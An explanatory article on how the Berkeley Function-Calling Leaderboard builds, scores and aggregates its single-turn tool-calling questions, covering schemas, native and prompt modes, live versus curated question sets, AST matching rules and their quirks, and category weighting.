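# Single-turn function-calling benchmarks: what the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and ACEBench measure

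## What a function call is and how a benchmark tests one

In function calling, or tool calling, a language model writes a structured request that other software can run. The request names a function and gives values for its inputs. Developers use function calling to connect models to other systems, such as weather services, order databases and email accounts. A function-calling benchmark gives a model a user's request and a list of available functions, then checks whether the model writes the right call. The best known is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have run since early 2024. ACEBench is a later benchmark with its own questions and scorer. Both include single-turn tests, in which the model answers one request once and never sees the result of a call.

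### Who does what

The model requests a function call but does not run the function. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes a contract between the model and the application around it. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like. The model writes a structured request, and the developer's code carries it out, except for a few built-in tools that run on Anthropic's servers. The model has access only to the function's description and, later, its result, not to the code behind it.

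OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, divides the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the user's request along with a list of functions.
2. The model returns a call.
3. The application runs the matching code.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or makes further calls.

If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model might return a call to a function named `get_weather` with Paris as the location. The application looks up the temperature, and the model puts it into a sentence.

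The model's only advance information about a function is its schema, a machine-readable description. A schema contains the function's name, a note on what it does, and its parameters, which are the inputs it accepts. Each parameter has a type, such as integer or string (a piece of text), and usually a short description. Some parameters allow only listed values, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. The schema also marks which parameters are required. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the schema, but a conforming call can still be wrong. For example, if the schema allows any text as a location, a call for London conforms even when the user asked about Paris.

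### One test item, from request to verdict

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of part of the leaderboard for another testing framework, reproduces one item in full. The user has been playing a game with an odd die that lands on six 60% of the time. If they roll it 20 times, the user wants to know, "what are the odds that I'll get exactly five sixes?" The item offers a single function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which calculates the probability of k successes in n trials. Its schema has three parameters:

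| Parameter | Type | Meaning | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n` | integer | number of trials | yes |
| `k` | integer | number of successes | yes |
| `p` | float (a decimal number) | probability of success | yes |

The benchmark stores a reference answer with the question, here `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), a study run on BFCL, defines an item as a query q, a set of available functions F, and a reference set C* of pairs (f, a), where f is a function and a assigns a value to each of its arguments. In the die question F has one member and C* has one pair. The model passes if the calls it writes match C*.

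A model could answer in any of these ways:

| Call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | right | agrees with the reference answer |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.167)` | wrong value | uses the chance for a fair die |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n="20", k=5, p=0.6)` | wrong type | gives text where the schema requires an integer |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5)` | missing parameter | omits `p`, which the schema requires |

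The three wrong calls all score zero, though they would have different effects in a working application. The fair-die call would run without an error and return about 13% instead of about 0.13%, and the user would have no reason to doubt the result. The call with text in place of a number might stop with an error, or the function might convert the text and return the right result. The call without `p` would normally fail immediately.

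This item comes from BFCL's executable split, and its record includes an instruction to compare execution results by exact match. For most single-turn questions, BFCL instead parses the written call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a breakdown of the call into its parts, and compares those parts with the reference answer without running anything. Neither method requires the model to calculate the probability itself, because the function is meant to do that.

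### Four abilities behind one mark

To pass, a model has to decide that a call is needed, choose the function, extract the values from the request, and write the call in valid syntax. The die question offers only one function, and it fits the request, so a model that always calls whatever is available gets the first two steps right. Extracting the values takes more care, because the model has to turn the word "five" into 5 and 60% into 0.6, and keep the six on the face of the die out of the arguments.

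*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) summarises other kinds of BFCL question. Some offer several functions, some need several calls, and some offer only functions that do not fit the request, so the correct response is to call none of them.

A pass rate does not show which ability failed. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), which tested models with fewer than two billion parameters, sorts failures by type. Its checker examined each reply in a fixed order, first trying to recover any JSON, the text format in which the models were supposed to write their calls. Of 658 failed replies, 588 failed at this first step. Another 27 named the wrong tool, 40 left parameters out of the call, and only 3 had wrong values.

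The error counts may understate how often small models misread a value, because the checker recorded only the earliest error in each reply. An unreadable reply might have contained a wrong value too. Qwen2.5-1.5B got every calculation, task-creation and email prompt right but all 20 weather prompts wrong. The researchers inspected the weather replies and attributed the failures to formatting. The model's weather score rose from 0% to 70% when they let it sample words with some randomness instead of always choosing the most likely one. Larger models probably make a different mix of errors, but the die question also uses a single mark to cover both reading the request and formatting the answer.

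### Native mode and prompt mode

How a call is formatted depends partly on how the benchmark presents the functions. In native mode, which BFCL labels FC, the test software puts the function schemas in a dedicated field of the provider's tool-calling interface, and the interface returns the call in a separate field. In prompt mode, the test software writes the schemas into the prompt as text and extracts the call from the text of the reply.

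The model reads and writes text in both cases. According to OpenAI's guide, its system inserts function definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax the company has trained the model to use. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes the same two conversions, both outside the model, for models that people run on their own machines. The server program renders the schemas into the prompt, then parses the generated text back into a structured call.

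The prompt that *SEAL* (2026) used for BFCL lists the schemas between one pair of tags and instructs the model to put each call, as a JSON object with a name and arguments, between another pair. If a model wrote the right binomial call as a line of Python with no tags, a parser built for that format would not detect it. A score therefore depends on the mode and the parser as well as the model.

Tang and Zheng show how far this can go. They sent the same native-mode request to four server programs:

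- Ollama refused it for the models Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before either model ran.
- llama.cpp ran the same model files and returned text.
- vLLM, with its default settings, refused the request for both models they tried.
- SGLang accepted the request but returned the call as ordinary text.

In the logs of the test software Tang and Zheng used, a refused request looked like a turn in which the model made no function call, so a simple count gave Phi-3 and Gemma-3 a score of 0%. When they supplied the tools as text instead, the four-billion-parameter Gemma-3 wrote a valid call on every turn it answered. Their main task was a multi-step coding job with only eight runs per model, which is too few to rank the models, but the refusals recurred when they switched to single-turn problems. BFCL is less prone to this confusion because, as Tang and Zheng note, it keeps the raw replies and counts empty turns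 and interface errors separately.

Parsers have caused trouble in runs of BFCL. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, found that the parser for two Gemma models could not properly read their output. For another model, Velvet-14B, they could not find out which call format it was trained on, and none of the plausible parsers they tried worked. Where a model supported both modes, they ran both and reported the better result. This is reasonable, but it makes their figures hard to compare with results from a single mode.

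BFCL's own software, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, requires a separate piece of code, called a handler, for each new model. Google's FunctionGemma, for example, marks its calls with special control tokens. In *Inquiry regarding the evaluation setup for FunctionGemma on BFCL benchmark*, Filip_Fan asked on Google's developer forum how to reproduce the model's published score, and was told that this takes a custom handler, which no official public version of BFCL includes. *ToolFailBench* (2026) kept the model mistral-7b off its main leaderboard because the parser may have contributed to its missing calls.

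The choice of mode can affect some models' scores much more than others'. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of longer tasks, compared the two modes in a setting with relatively few tools. Claude-4-Sonnet scored 62.28 in native mode and 35.55 in prompt mode. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 46.80 and 45.79, and a large Qwen3 model scored higher in prompt mode (49.66) than in native mode (44.82). *MCPVerse* attributes Claude's drop to a mismatch between the prompt's format and the format used in the model's training. These are not single-turn scores, so the gaps may differ in size on BFCL.

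### What a single-turn test leaves out

In OpenAI's five-step exchange, a single-turn test stops after step two. It cannot show whether the model would correctly report the odds after the function returned 0.0013 or misread the figure as 1.3%. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that connects models to real tool servers, human reviewers sorted failures into choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong input, and misinterpreting correct data it returned. A single-turn test cannot detect the last of these.

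Single-turn scoring also gives no credit for recovering from an error, because it counts only the first attempt. In a working application, the call without `p` would probably produce an error message, and the model could add the missing value and try again. Single-turn scoring can therefore understate how well a model would perform in use.

Single-turn tests also don't cover asking the user for missing information. If the user in the die question had not given the number of rolls, the model should have asked for it, and it would have needed a second turn to use the answer. BFCL tests this in its multi-turn part, where some requests leave out a key detail that the model has to ask for. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that leading models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open challenges.

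### Benchmarks before BFCL

Earlier tests of tool use had trouble keeping the services behind the functions stable and judging the answers. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoided outside services by building its own. Engineers spent 98 person-days on 73 working APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) and froze the results of web searches so that every run would use the same data. Annotators then wrote 314 dialogues containing 753 calls, at about $8 a dialogue, which made a larger test expensive. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger test, ToolBench, which used 16,464 live APIs from the marketplace RapidAPI. Because those services kept changing and a request could have any number of valid solutions, ToolBench stored no fixed reference answers and used ChatGPT to judge whether a model had succeeded. *ToolLLM* reported that ChatGPT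 agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 44.4% of ToolBench's API calls still worked, and every method it re-ran scored below its published result. The judge was also inconsistent. Over three runs each on the same 200 tasks, it rated between 151 and 168 tasks as solvable for one method and between 116 and 132 for another. ToolBench counted an unsolvable task as a pass, so the second method gained points for tasks it had not solved.

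The Gorilla project at Berkeley scored function calls by comparing syntax trees, which requires neither live services nor a judge. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, collected 1,645 API calls for loading machine-learning models from public libraries. They compared the syntax tree of each generated call with a stored one, checking selected arguments and ignoring optional ones. They also trained a model, Gorilla, on part of this data and tested it on the rest, where it scored 59.13% on one library's calls against 38.70% for GPT-4. BFCL applied syntax-tree scoring to a much wider range of functions. It was online by 13 March 2024, when Willison (2024), in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, pointed out that the team's own Gorilla model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. The software package released in March 2026 still runs a Gorilla model by default. A team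 that writes the questions, sets the matching rules and enters a model could favour that model without meaning to. However, BFCL is open source, so outsiders can inspect the questions and run the scorer.

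## The Berkeley test sets: curated and live questions, and the kinds of call

Patil and colleagues launched the leaderboard on 26 February 2024 with questions that experts had written or curated, now called the non-live set. On 20 August 2024 they released version 2, which added the live set of questions and functions from users. Both sets contain the same kinds of call question, but in very different proportions, and models usually score lower on the live set.

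### Kinds of question

If an application offers a single weather function and a user asks for the weather in Paris, BFCL would class this, like the die question, as a simple question because it involves one function and one call. Most mistakes are therefore in the argument values or the syntax. *ParaTool* (2026), a study of how to build knowledge of tools into a model, leaves simple questions out of its tests because they are the easiest kind.

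That description fits the Python questions better than the rest. The non-live set also has simple questions about Java and JavaScript functions, whose parameters have types from those languages, such as Java's HashMap (a table of keys and values). The model has to write each value in a form that fits the type. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), Qwen3-32B got 95.75% of the Python questions right, but 62% of the Java questions and 74% of the JavaScript ones. Some of the difference may come from unclear wording, because the team has had to reword Java and JavaScript questions.

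The mixture of languages probably explains why some published scores are lower on simple questions than on multiple questions, even though multiple questions give the model more to do. *TOUMAII* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training tool-calling models, reports scores of 73% to 76% on non-live simple questions and 93% to 95% on non-live multiple questions.

A "multiple" question offers several functions, but the request needs only one. If the application also had a flight search and a currency converter, the model would have to choose the weather function before filling in its arguments. The choice is harder when the functions are similar. For example, one list in the live set has a function for searching the news and another for general look-ups, and the model should use the general one to answer "who is ji sung park?"

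A parallel question gives the model one function that it must call several times in the same reply. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and London, the model has to write two calls, with the right city in each, and it fails if it writes only one.

A parallel multiple question combines both demands. For example, the user might ask for the weather in Paris and London and the value of 100 euros in pounds, which takes two weather calls and one conversion call. The whole set of calls has to match the reference answer, so each additional call gives the model another chance to fail.

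Irrelevance questions test whether a model refrains from calling a function when none on offer fits the request, so a model that never calls anything passes all of them. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of another program that runs the benchmark, reproduces one from the non-live set. The user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only function available calculates body mass index from a person's weight and height. The correct response is to make no call, but a model could mistakenly use the triangle's height as the person's height and its base as the weight.

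Relevance questions, which appear only in the live set, test for the opposite mistake. At least one of the functions fits the request, and the model passes by making a call. According to EvalScope, these questions do not count towards the final score.

### How many questions of each kind

EvalScope gives the size of every category in the October 2025 release of BFCL's software:

| Kind of question | Non-live | Live |
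|---|---|---|
| Simple | 550 (400 Python, 100 Java, 50 JavaScript) | 258 |
| Multiple | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel multiple | 200 | 24 |
| All call questions | 1,150 | 1,351 |
| Irrelevance | 240 | 884 |
| Relevance | none | 16 |
| All single-turn questions | 1,390 | 2,251 |

The call questions add up to 2,501. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same total for the test set it uses. Irrelevance and relevance questions bring the single-turn total to 3,641.

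The non-live counts are round numbers, presumably because the team decided in advance how many questions of each kind it wanted. The live counts look more like a record of what users sent. More than three quarters of the live call questions are in the "multiple" category, and very few need several calls at once. People may seldom make such requests, or the contributors may not have thought to try them.

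The live parallel category has only 16 questions, so each is worth 6.25 percentage points. All nine sets of results in *TOUMAII* show exactly 75% in this category, or 12 correct answers. The live parallel multiple category has 24 questions. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) highlights a rise from 58.33% to 70.83% there, a difference of three questions.

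### Where the questions came from

The curated questions read like exercises. The triangle question states each number with its unit, and none of the simple Python questions is longer than 303 characters. A clear request usually has one right call, which makes the reference answer easier to write. But researchers who invent requests may not phrase them as users would, and may overlook unusual functions. A model's training data may also contain the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Once a benchmark is public, a developer can train on it by accident.

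The team hoped the live set would reduce these problems. Gorilla describes the data as contributed by companies and open-source projects. The requests had not appeared in a public benchmark, and they came with functions people had written for their own purposes.

The difference in wording is obvious from the first question in the live multiple category, which begins "update my latte to a large size with coconut milk". The user wants the drink extra sweet, asks for it to be "served 'boiling hot' as the special request", and adds that the drink's ID is "latte". One function on offer changes food orders and another, `ChaDri.change_drink`, changes drinks. The right call has two parameters, and one of them is itself a group of settings:

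| Setting | Value in the reference answer |
|---|---|
| drink ID | latte |
| size | large |
| milk | coconut |
| sweetness | extra |
| temperature | hot |
| special instructions | any of four wordings of "boiling hot" |

In the die question, each of the three values has an obvious place. Here the model has to work out that "latte" is an ID as well as a drink. It also has to set the temperature to hot, although the user mentioned heat only in the special request.

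Other live questions are in Vietnamese, Korean, Chinese or Indonesian, and one is a request in mixed English and Korean to switch on a living-room air conditioner. Some include instructions that a developer had written for an assistant, such as a set containing the line "your brain is not continuously thinking". The subjects include Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software), job interviews, and Tesco stores near Letterkenny in Ireland. Live multiple questions are not much longer on average than non-live ones, at about 149 characters against 121, but the longest has 4,828 characters, against 229 for the longest non-live one. The longest live irrelevance question has 10,805 characters.

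People actually typed the requests in the live set, but many of them look like developers trying out function calling. One person gives a name and asks to use the "core functionality of this tool", and the correct call is to a function named `my_core_function`. Another request is for the assistant to search its memory for "shishir's birthday". The reference answer to a related question gives the full name, Shishir Patil, who is the benchmark's first listed author, so some of the requests seem to have come from people close to the project. The live set is more varied than the curated one, but it is not a representative sample of what customers ask of working products.

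Many near-duplicates remain after whatever filtering the team did. Near the start of the live multiple category, fifteen consecutive questions appear to share one list of functions. Three of them are requests to stop the same washing machine, with the same reference answer, and two others ask who the footballer Park Ji-sung is. The question numbers seem to record these groups. The last is 1052-279-0, which suggests about 280 groups for 1,053 questions. If so, the category covers far fewer applications than its size implies.

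A repeated request can test something new if the available functions are different, because it then needs a different call. Two questions use the same words to ask how much money is left from $100 after a donation of $40. The reference answer is to add 100 and −40 in one, and to subtract 40 from 100 in the other.

The reference answers vary in how much different wording they allow. The answer to the latte question allows four versions of the special instruction, but the answer to a request for the weather in "Ha Noi" allows only "Ha Noi, Vietnam" as the location. For an English request to stop the washing machine in the utility room, the only accepted command is in Korean. Strict answers like these may be fair if the function's description specifies the format, but a model can interpret the request correctly and still fail.

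### Why live scores are lower

Qwen3-32B's results in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* show the usual pattern:

| Kind of question | Non-live (%) | Live (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (Python only for non-live) | 95.75 | 87.98 |
| Multiple | 96.00 | 80.72 |
| Parallel | 93.00 | 81.25 |
| Parallel multiple | 91.50 | 66.67 |
| Irrelevance | 80.00 | 73.42 |

In the non-live set, this model scores about the same on "multiple" questions, which include extra functions, as on simple Python questions, so the unneeded functions are probably easy to rule out. On live "multiple" questions, it scores 15 points lower.

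A low score on the live questions is weak evidence that a model picks the wrong functions, because wrong choices account for only a small part of the errors, at least in a smaller model. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on the live multiple questions twice, once with every function available and once with only the functions used in the reference answer. Removing the choice raised the score from 74.93% to 78.73%. The model still failed more than a fifth of the questions, so most of its errors must come from the values, the format, the decision whether to call a function at all, or mistakes in the reference answers.

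### What "live" means

"Live" refers to where the questions came from. It does not mean that the team keeps adding questions or that the functions connect to working services.

There is fairly strong evidence that the team has not refreshed the set since 2024. A maintainer, HuanzhiMao, in *[BFCL] How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?*, put the version 2 set at 2,251 questions, the same total as in the October 2025 release. The post lists 875 irrelevance questions and 41 relevance questions. It also lists "7 multiple", an obvious misprint, since the total requires 1,037. By October 2025 the relevance category had lost 25 questions, while multiple had gained 16 and irrelevance 9. These changes cancel out, so the team most likely moved existing questions between categories.

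It has also corrected individual items. *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.3)* (2025), the July 2025 release notes, lists fixes to six live questions for errors including a wrong date and a copy-and-paste mistake, but no new batch of questions. The same model may therefore score slightly differently on different releases.

More recent results also fit the old set. The live scores that *TOUMAII* reported in November 2026 match whole numbers of correct answers out of 258, 1,053, 16 and 24 questions. For example, 77.91% on live simple questions is 201 out of 258. This alone isn't proof, because the study could have used an older copy of the benchmark.

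Patil and colleagues list a new batch of user-contributed questions and a way to measure contamination among their plans. The list is undated and is weak evidence of whether this work has been done, particularly as it still included the agentic leaderboard as a future project after that leaderboard had launched.

The live set no longer offers much protection against contamination. Its questions were new to models in August 2024, but they and the reference answers have been public for more than two years. Any model whose developers collected training data after that date could have been trained on them. The messier wording and unusual functions are still useful for testing, but a high live score from a recent model does not show that it can handle requests that were not in its training data.

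Functions in the live questions may be named after real services, such as OpenWeatherMap, Uber and DuckDuckGo, but syntax-tree scoring does not run the calls, so it does not contact those services. If OpenWeatherMap changed its interface, the live weather questions and their answers would stay the same. Patil and colleagues chose syntax-tree scoring so that they could cover thousands of functions. In Gorilla's March 2026 instructions, web search is the only test category that needs an outside service, apart from any service that runs the model.

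Leaving out the live set to avoid changing public APIs would therefore be unnecessary, and it would remove more than half of the call questions, generally the harder ones. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), who tested compact alternatives to JSON in *Notation Matters*, report BFCL results for the non-live categories. They say they dropped parts of two other benchmarks, MCP-Universe and MCPToolBenchPP, because of trouble with outside services, which were part of the test in those benchmarks.

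Published descriptions of the two sets are often unreliable on other points too. Chen and colleagues call the live set "hand-crafted", a term that better fits the curated set. Yuan and colleagues place the Java and JavaScript questions in the live set, but in the software they belong to the non-live set. Anyone comparing scores from different papers should check which categories each paper used, since a "live" or "non-live" average may not cover the same questions.

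### Later versions and the categories that ran calls

Versions 3 and 4 left the single-turn sets largely unchanged and added longer tasks. Version 3, which Patil and colleagues announced on 21 September 2024, introduced multi-turn tasks, in which the model makes a series of calls and the benchmark checks the resulting state of the system. Version 4 followed on 17 July 2025 and added web search, memory management, and tests of how much a model's results depend on the format of the prompt (format sensitivity). The October 2025 release has 800 multi-turn tasks, 465 memory tasks and 200 web search tasks. Single-turn questions still make up about 70% of the 5,106 items in that release, but they count for only 30% of the overall score in version 4.

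Early versions of BFCL also had executable categories, like the one that contains the die question, in which the software ran the model's calls. These categories may have led to the idea that BFCL depends on public APIs, because some of their calls went to outside services. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, a guide to running versions 2 and 3, says these tests need at least four API keys (access codes for online services). The services included one for exchange rates and one for film data. Results from such services can change, and the team had to update some stored answers.

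The leaderboard had dropped its executable categories by July 2025, according to *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.3)*. The version of BFCL in Inspect Evals still ran the simple executable questions by default in February 2026, so a "BFCL" score from that program may come entirely from a category that the leaderboard no longer uses.

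## How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call and computes its totals

BFCL has scored all its single-turn call questions by AST matching since it dropped its executable categories. In 2025 Meta copied the version 3 scorer into Llama Stack, its toolkit for building AI applications. That code change, *feat*, contains the scoring rules.

### The steps of AST matching

For a question that needs one call, the scorer works through these steps:

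1. **Parse the output.** It reads the reply as a function call in Python, Java or JavaScript. If it cannot, the answer is wrong.
2. **Count the calls.** There must be exactly one.
3. **Match the function name.** The name must be the same as in the reference answer.
4. **Check the required parameters.** The call must include every parameter that the schema marks as required.
5. **Look for unexpected parameters.** Every parameter in the call must appear in both the schema and the reference answer.
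6. **Check types and values.** Each value must have the right type and agree with one of the accepted values.
7. **Check what the model left out.** The call may omit a parameter from the reference answer only if that answer marks it as optional.

The scorer stops at the first failure and gives no partial credit.

The parser adds missing square brackets around a call and evaluates simple arithmetic, so `p=60/100` counts the same as `p=0.6` in the die question. But it ignores most values passed without a parameter name, so the scorer would find no `n` in `calc_binomial_probability(20, 5, 0.6)` and mark the call wrong, even though Python would run it.

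Some models do not accept a dot in a function name like `ChaDri.change_drink`, so the test software has to replace the dot with an underscore. EvalScope has a setting to account for this when it scores the call. If the setting is wrong, a model could fail even though it chose the right function.

### Optional parameters

The reference answer gives a list of accepted values for each parameter. An empty string in the list means that the model may leave the parameter out. Suppose the die function had an extra setting, `decimals`, for rounding the result. The reference answer might then be:

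```
{"calc_binomial_probability":
  {"n": [20], "k": [5], "p": [0.6], "decimals": [4, ""]}}
```

If the reference answer allowed a model either to write `decimals=4` or to omit the setting, `decimals=3` would fail. If it listed only 4, the model would have to include the setting, even if the schema made it optional and gave 4 as the default. If the reference answer did not mention `decimals`, any call that used it would fail, even though the schema allowed it.

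BFCL's scorer treats a parameter as optional if the reference answer includes an empty string among its accepted values. The scorer doesn't look up default values, so the person who writes the reference answer has to mark each parameter that can be harmlessly omitted. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that chooses the cheapest suitable model for each tool-calling request, correctly reports that there is no such lookup. Its claim that the scorer treats every parameter in the reference answer as required is too strong.

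### Comparing values

The rule for comparing a value depends on its type. In Python questions, the scorer uses these rules:

| Type | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Integer | the same number, written as an integer (`20.0` fails) |
| Float | the same number; an integer is also acceptable |
| True or false | the same value |
| String | the same text after some clean-up |
| List | the same items in the same order |
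| Dictionary (named settings) | the same names in any order, each with an accepted value |
| List of dictionaries | the same number of dictionaries in the same order |

For Java and JavaScript questions, the scorer first requires every value as text and then converts it to the type in the schema.

The dictionary rule applies to the live question about the latte, where size, milk and temperature are settings inside one parameter. The model can give them in any order. Each setting has its own list of accepted values, and an empty string in that list makes the setting optional. According to a comment in the code, the rule does not work for dictionaries inside other dictionaries, but the test set contained none.

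The check is stricter for lists, where order matters. If a user orders a pizza with mushrooms and olives, a call that lists olives first fails unless the reference answer includes that order too. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own scorer, which ignores the order of items in a simple list. Ignoring order would be fairer for pizza toppings, but it would also accept a map location with latitude and longitude swapped. Their scorer includes several other changes, which together raised one model's score on BFCL's single-turn questions from 84.13% to 86.73%.

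Reusing BFCL's scorer on other data can cause much larger problems. BFCL's schemas label a group of settings "dict", while JSON schemas usually use "object". The scorer does not recognise "object" and stops processing the question. A very low score on a converted dataset may therefore come from the conversion.

### How much the wording can vary

Published accounts disagree about how the scorer treats text. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, it strips punctuation and converts all values to lower case. Agarwal and colleagues say that differences in case, spacing and punctuation make correct calls fail.

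The code mostly supports the first account. Before comparing two strings, the scorer converts them to lower case, turns single quotes into double quotes, and removes spaces, commas, full stops, slashes, hyphens, underscores, asterisks and carets (^). According to a comment in the code, a model should not lose marks for writing "April 1 2024" without the comma.

The second account is right about some cases. The scorer keeps other punctuation, including colons and brackets. A timestamp with a T between the date and time does not match one with a space, because the scorer keeps the T. The scorer also does not ignore differences in case or punctuation in a list inside a dictionary, or in the name of a variable that stands in for a value.

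The clean-up removes differences in formatting, but it does not match different expressions that mean the same thing. For the live weather question whose only accepted location is "Ha Noi, Vietnam", a model could write "hanoi vietnam" and pass. "Hanoi" alone would fail, although any weather service would probably accept it. Similarly, "IL" matches "Illinois" only if the reference answer lists both.

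Removing punctuation can also make a wrong value match the right one. The dates 1/12/2024 and 11/2/2024 both become 1122024. If a function takes a formula as text, `x**2` and `x^2` both become `x2`, which is useful because both mean x squared. But `x*2` and `x-2` also become `x2`, so a model could give the wrong formula and pass. This only happens when the two values differ in nothing but punctuation, so it is probably much rarer than a correct answer in a wording that the reference answer does not list.

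### Several calls in one reply

For parallel and parallel multiple questions, the scorer first checks that the model wrote the right number of calls. It then goes through the reference answer's calls in order and pairs each one with the first matching call from the model that hasn't already been paired. The order of the model's calls does not matter.

Suppose a user asks for the sales tax on purchases of $40 in Chicago, $25.50 in Denver and $60 in Boston. The function `sales_tax` requires an amount, a city and a state. The reference answer contains three calls:

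| Reference call | Amount | City | Accepted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Chicago | Illinois, IL |
| 2 | 25.5 | Denver | Colorado, CO |
| 3 | 60 | Boston | Massachusetts, MA |

A model replies with the cities in a different order:

```
[sales_tax(amount=60, city="Boston", state="MA"),
 sales_tax(amount=40, city="chicago", state="Illinois"),
 sales_tax(amount=25.5, city="Denver", state="Colo.")]
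```

The response contains the expected three calls. The scorer looks for the Chicago call first. It tries the Boston call, which fails because 60 does not match 40. The next call matches, since the scorer ignores the lowercase "c" in "chicago". The scorer then looks for the Denver call. The Boston call fails again, and the last call has the right amount and city, but the scorer converts "Colo." to "colo", which matches neither "colorado" nor "co". No other calls are left to try, so the scorer marks the whole question wrong without looking for the expected Boston call.

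If the model had written "CO", it would have passed without changing the order of its calls. If it had left out the call for Denver, or added a fourth call for the total, it would have failed for having the wrong number of calls. One unusual abbreviation scores zero, the same as three wrong calls.

This rule makes sense for a user who wants all three results, but small error rates add up. A model with a 95% chance of getting each call right would get all three right only about 86% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Mistakes in one reply are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands the format of a parameter will probably repeat the error in every call.

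The search can also reject a correct set of calls, although this should be rare. Suppose one reference call accepts either of two values and a later one accepts only the first of them. If the scorer matches the model's call with the first value to the earlier reference call, no remaining call fits the later one, and the scorer does not go back to try the other pairing.

### When the right answer is no call

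For irrelevance questions, the scorer checks only whether it can find a function call in the reply. If the scorer finds none, the model passes. An explanation that no function fits, an empty list and a string of nonsense all get full marks.

A malformed call can also pass. In the triangle question, the only function calculates body mass index, so the model should not call it. If the model tries to call it anyway but omits the closing bracket, as in `determine_body_mass_index(weight=10, height=5`, the scorer cannot parse the call and counts the response as a correct decision not to call a function.

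Relevance questions use the opposite rule. The model passes if its reply contains any call that the scorer can parse. The scorer does not compare the function or the values with a reference answer, so a call to the wrong function also passes. A relevance score therefore shows only that a model tried to call a function.

### Matching a call or running it

AST matching can reject a call that returns the right answer, because it checks only how the call is written. In the die question, getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls is the same as getting exactly fifteen rolls that are not sixes, so `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` gives the same probability as the expected call. AST matching would reject it because the values are different, but a test that ran the call and allowed for rounding would accept it.

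Running a call can be the looser test. BFCL's old executable categories compared results in three ways. Some questions, such as the one about the die, required an exact match. For numbers that change over time, the code in Llama Stack allows a difference of 20%, although the figure in the comment beside it is 5%. For other results, the scorer checked only the structure, such as whether a dictionary contained the right field names. If the user asked about Paris and the model requested the weather in London, the call could pass because the reply would have the same fields.

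| Case | AST matching | Running the call |
|---|---|---|
| Different values that give the same result | fails unless the reference answer lists them | can pass |
| Wrong city, with a result in the same format | fails | passes if the test checks only structure |
| Wrong date that looks right without its slashes | passes | fails if the result has to match exactly |
| Outside service is down | no effect | fails |

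Matching's main advantage is that it needs only a schema and a reference answer. Nobody has to build the function, open an account with the service or create data for it to return, so BFCL can cover many functions. Agarwal and colleagues also decided against running most calls, because their questions involved thousands of functions, many of which belonged to private services. Some calls would also be unsafe to run, such as one of their examples that places an order for shares.

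But the people who write the questions have to think of every acceptable answer. Listing all the ways to write a city, a date or a special instruction takes much more care than adding a function. Running the call avoids some of this work because different values can lead to the same result.

### From questions to group scores

BFCL combines its question scores in several stages. Version 4 uses these formulas:

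| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Non-live simple | average of the Python, Java and JavaScript scores |
| Non-live | average of simple, multiple, parallel and parallel multiple |
| Live | correct answers divided by the number of live call questions |
| Irrelevance | average of the non-live and live irrelevance scores |
| Agentic | average of web search and memory |
| Overall | 40% agentic, 30% multi-turn, 10% non-live, 10% live, 10% irrelevance |

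A sample run from EvalScope confirms the non-live formula. The model scored 100% on Python, 50% on Java and 60% on JavaScript, which average to 70% for simple questions. It scored 90% in each of the other three categories. The four categories average 85%, which matches the sample's non-live score.

Because this formula doesn't weight categories by size, some questions count much more than others. The three languages have equal weight, but there are 400 Python questions and only 50 JavaScript ones. Each Python question is worth 1/4,800 of the non-live score, while each JavaScript question is worth 1/600. One JavaScript question counts as much as eight Python questions, and one Java question counts as much as four.

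This can change a score noticeably. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Qwen3-32B answered 87.6% of the simple questions correctly, but BFCL's method gives it 77.25% because it did much worse on Java and JavaScript than on Python. *Small agents should know what their tools do* uses the same three-language average, so its "simple" scores can't be compared with Python-only scores.

The live score counts every call question equally. HuanzhiMao, a maintainer, explained that the team wanted the score to reflect what people ask for in practice. If users mostly send "multiple" requests, that category should count most. It does dominate the live score, and the few parallel questions barely affect it.

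Version 4 appears to have kept this method. LLM Reference's *BFCL* (2026), which copies results from the official leaderboard, gives detailed scores for twelve models, and every live score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 1,351. For example, Qwen3-32B's 82.01% is 1,108 correct answers. Averages of the four category scores would almost never fit this pattern.

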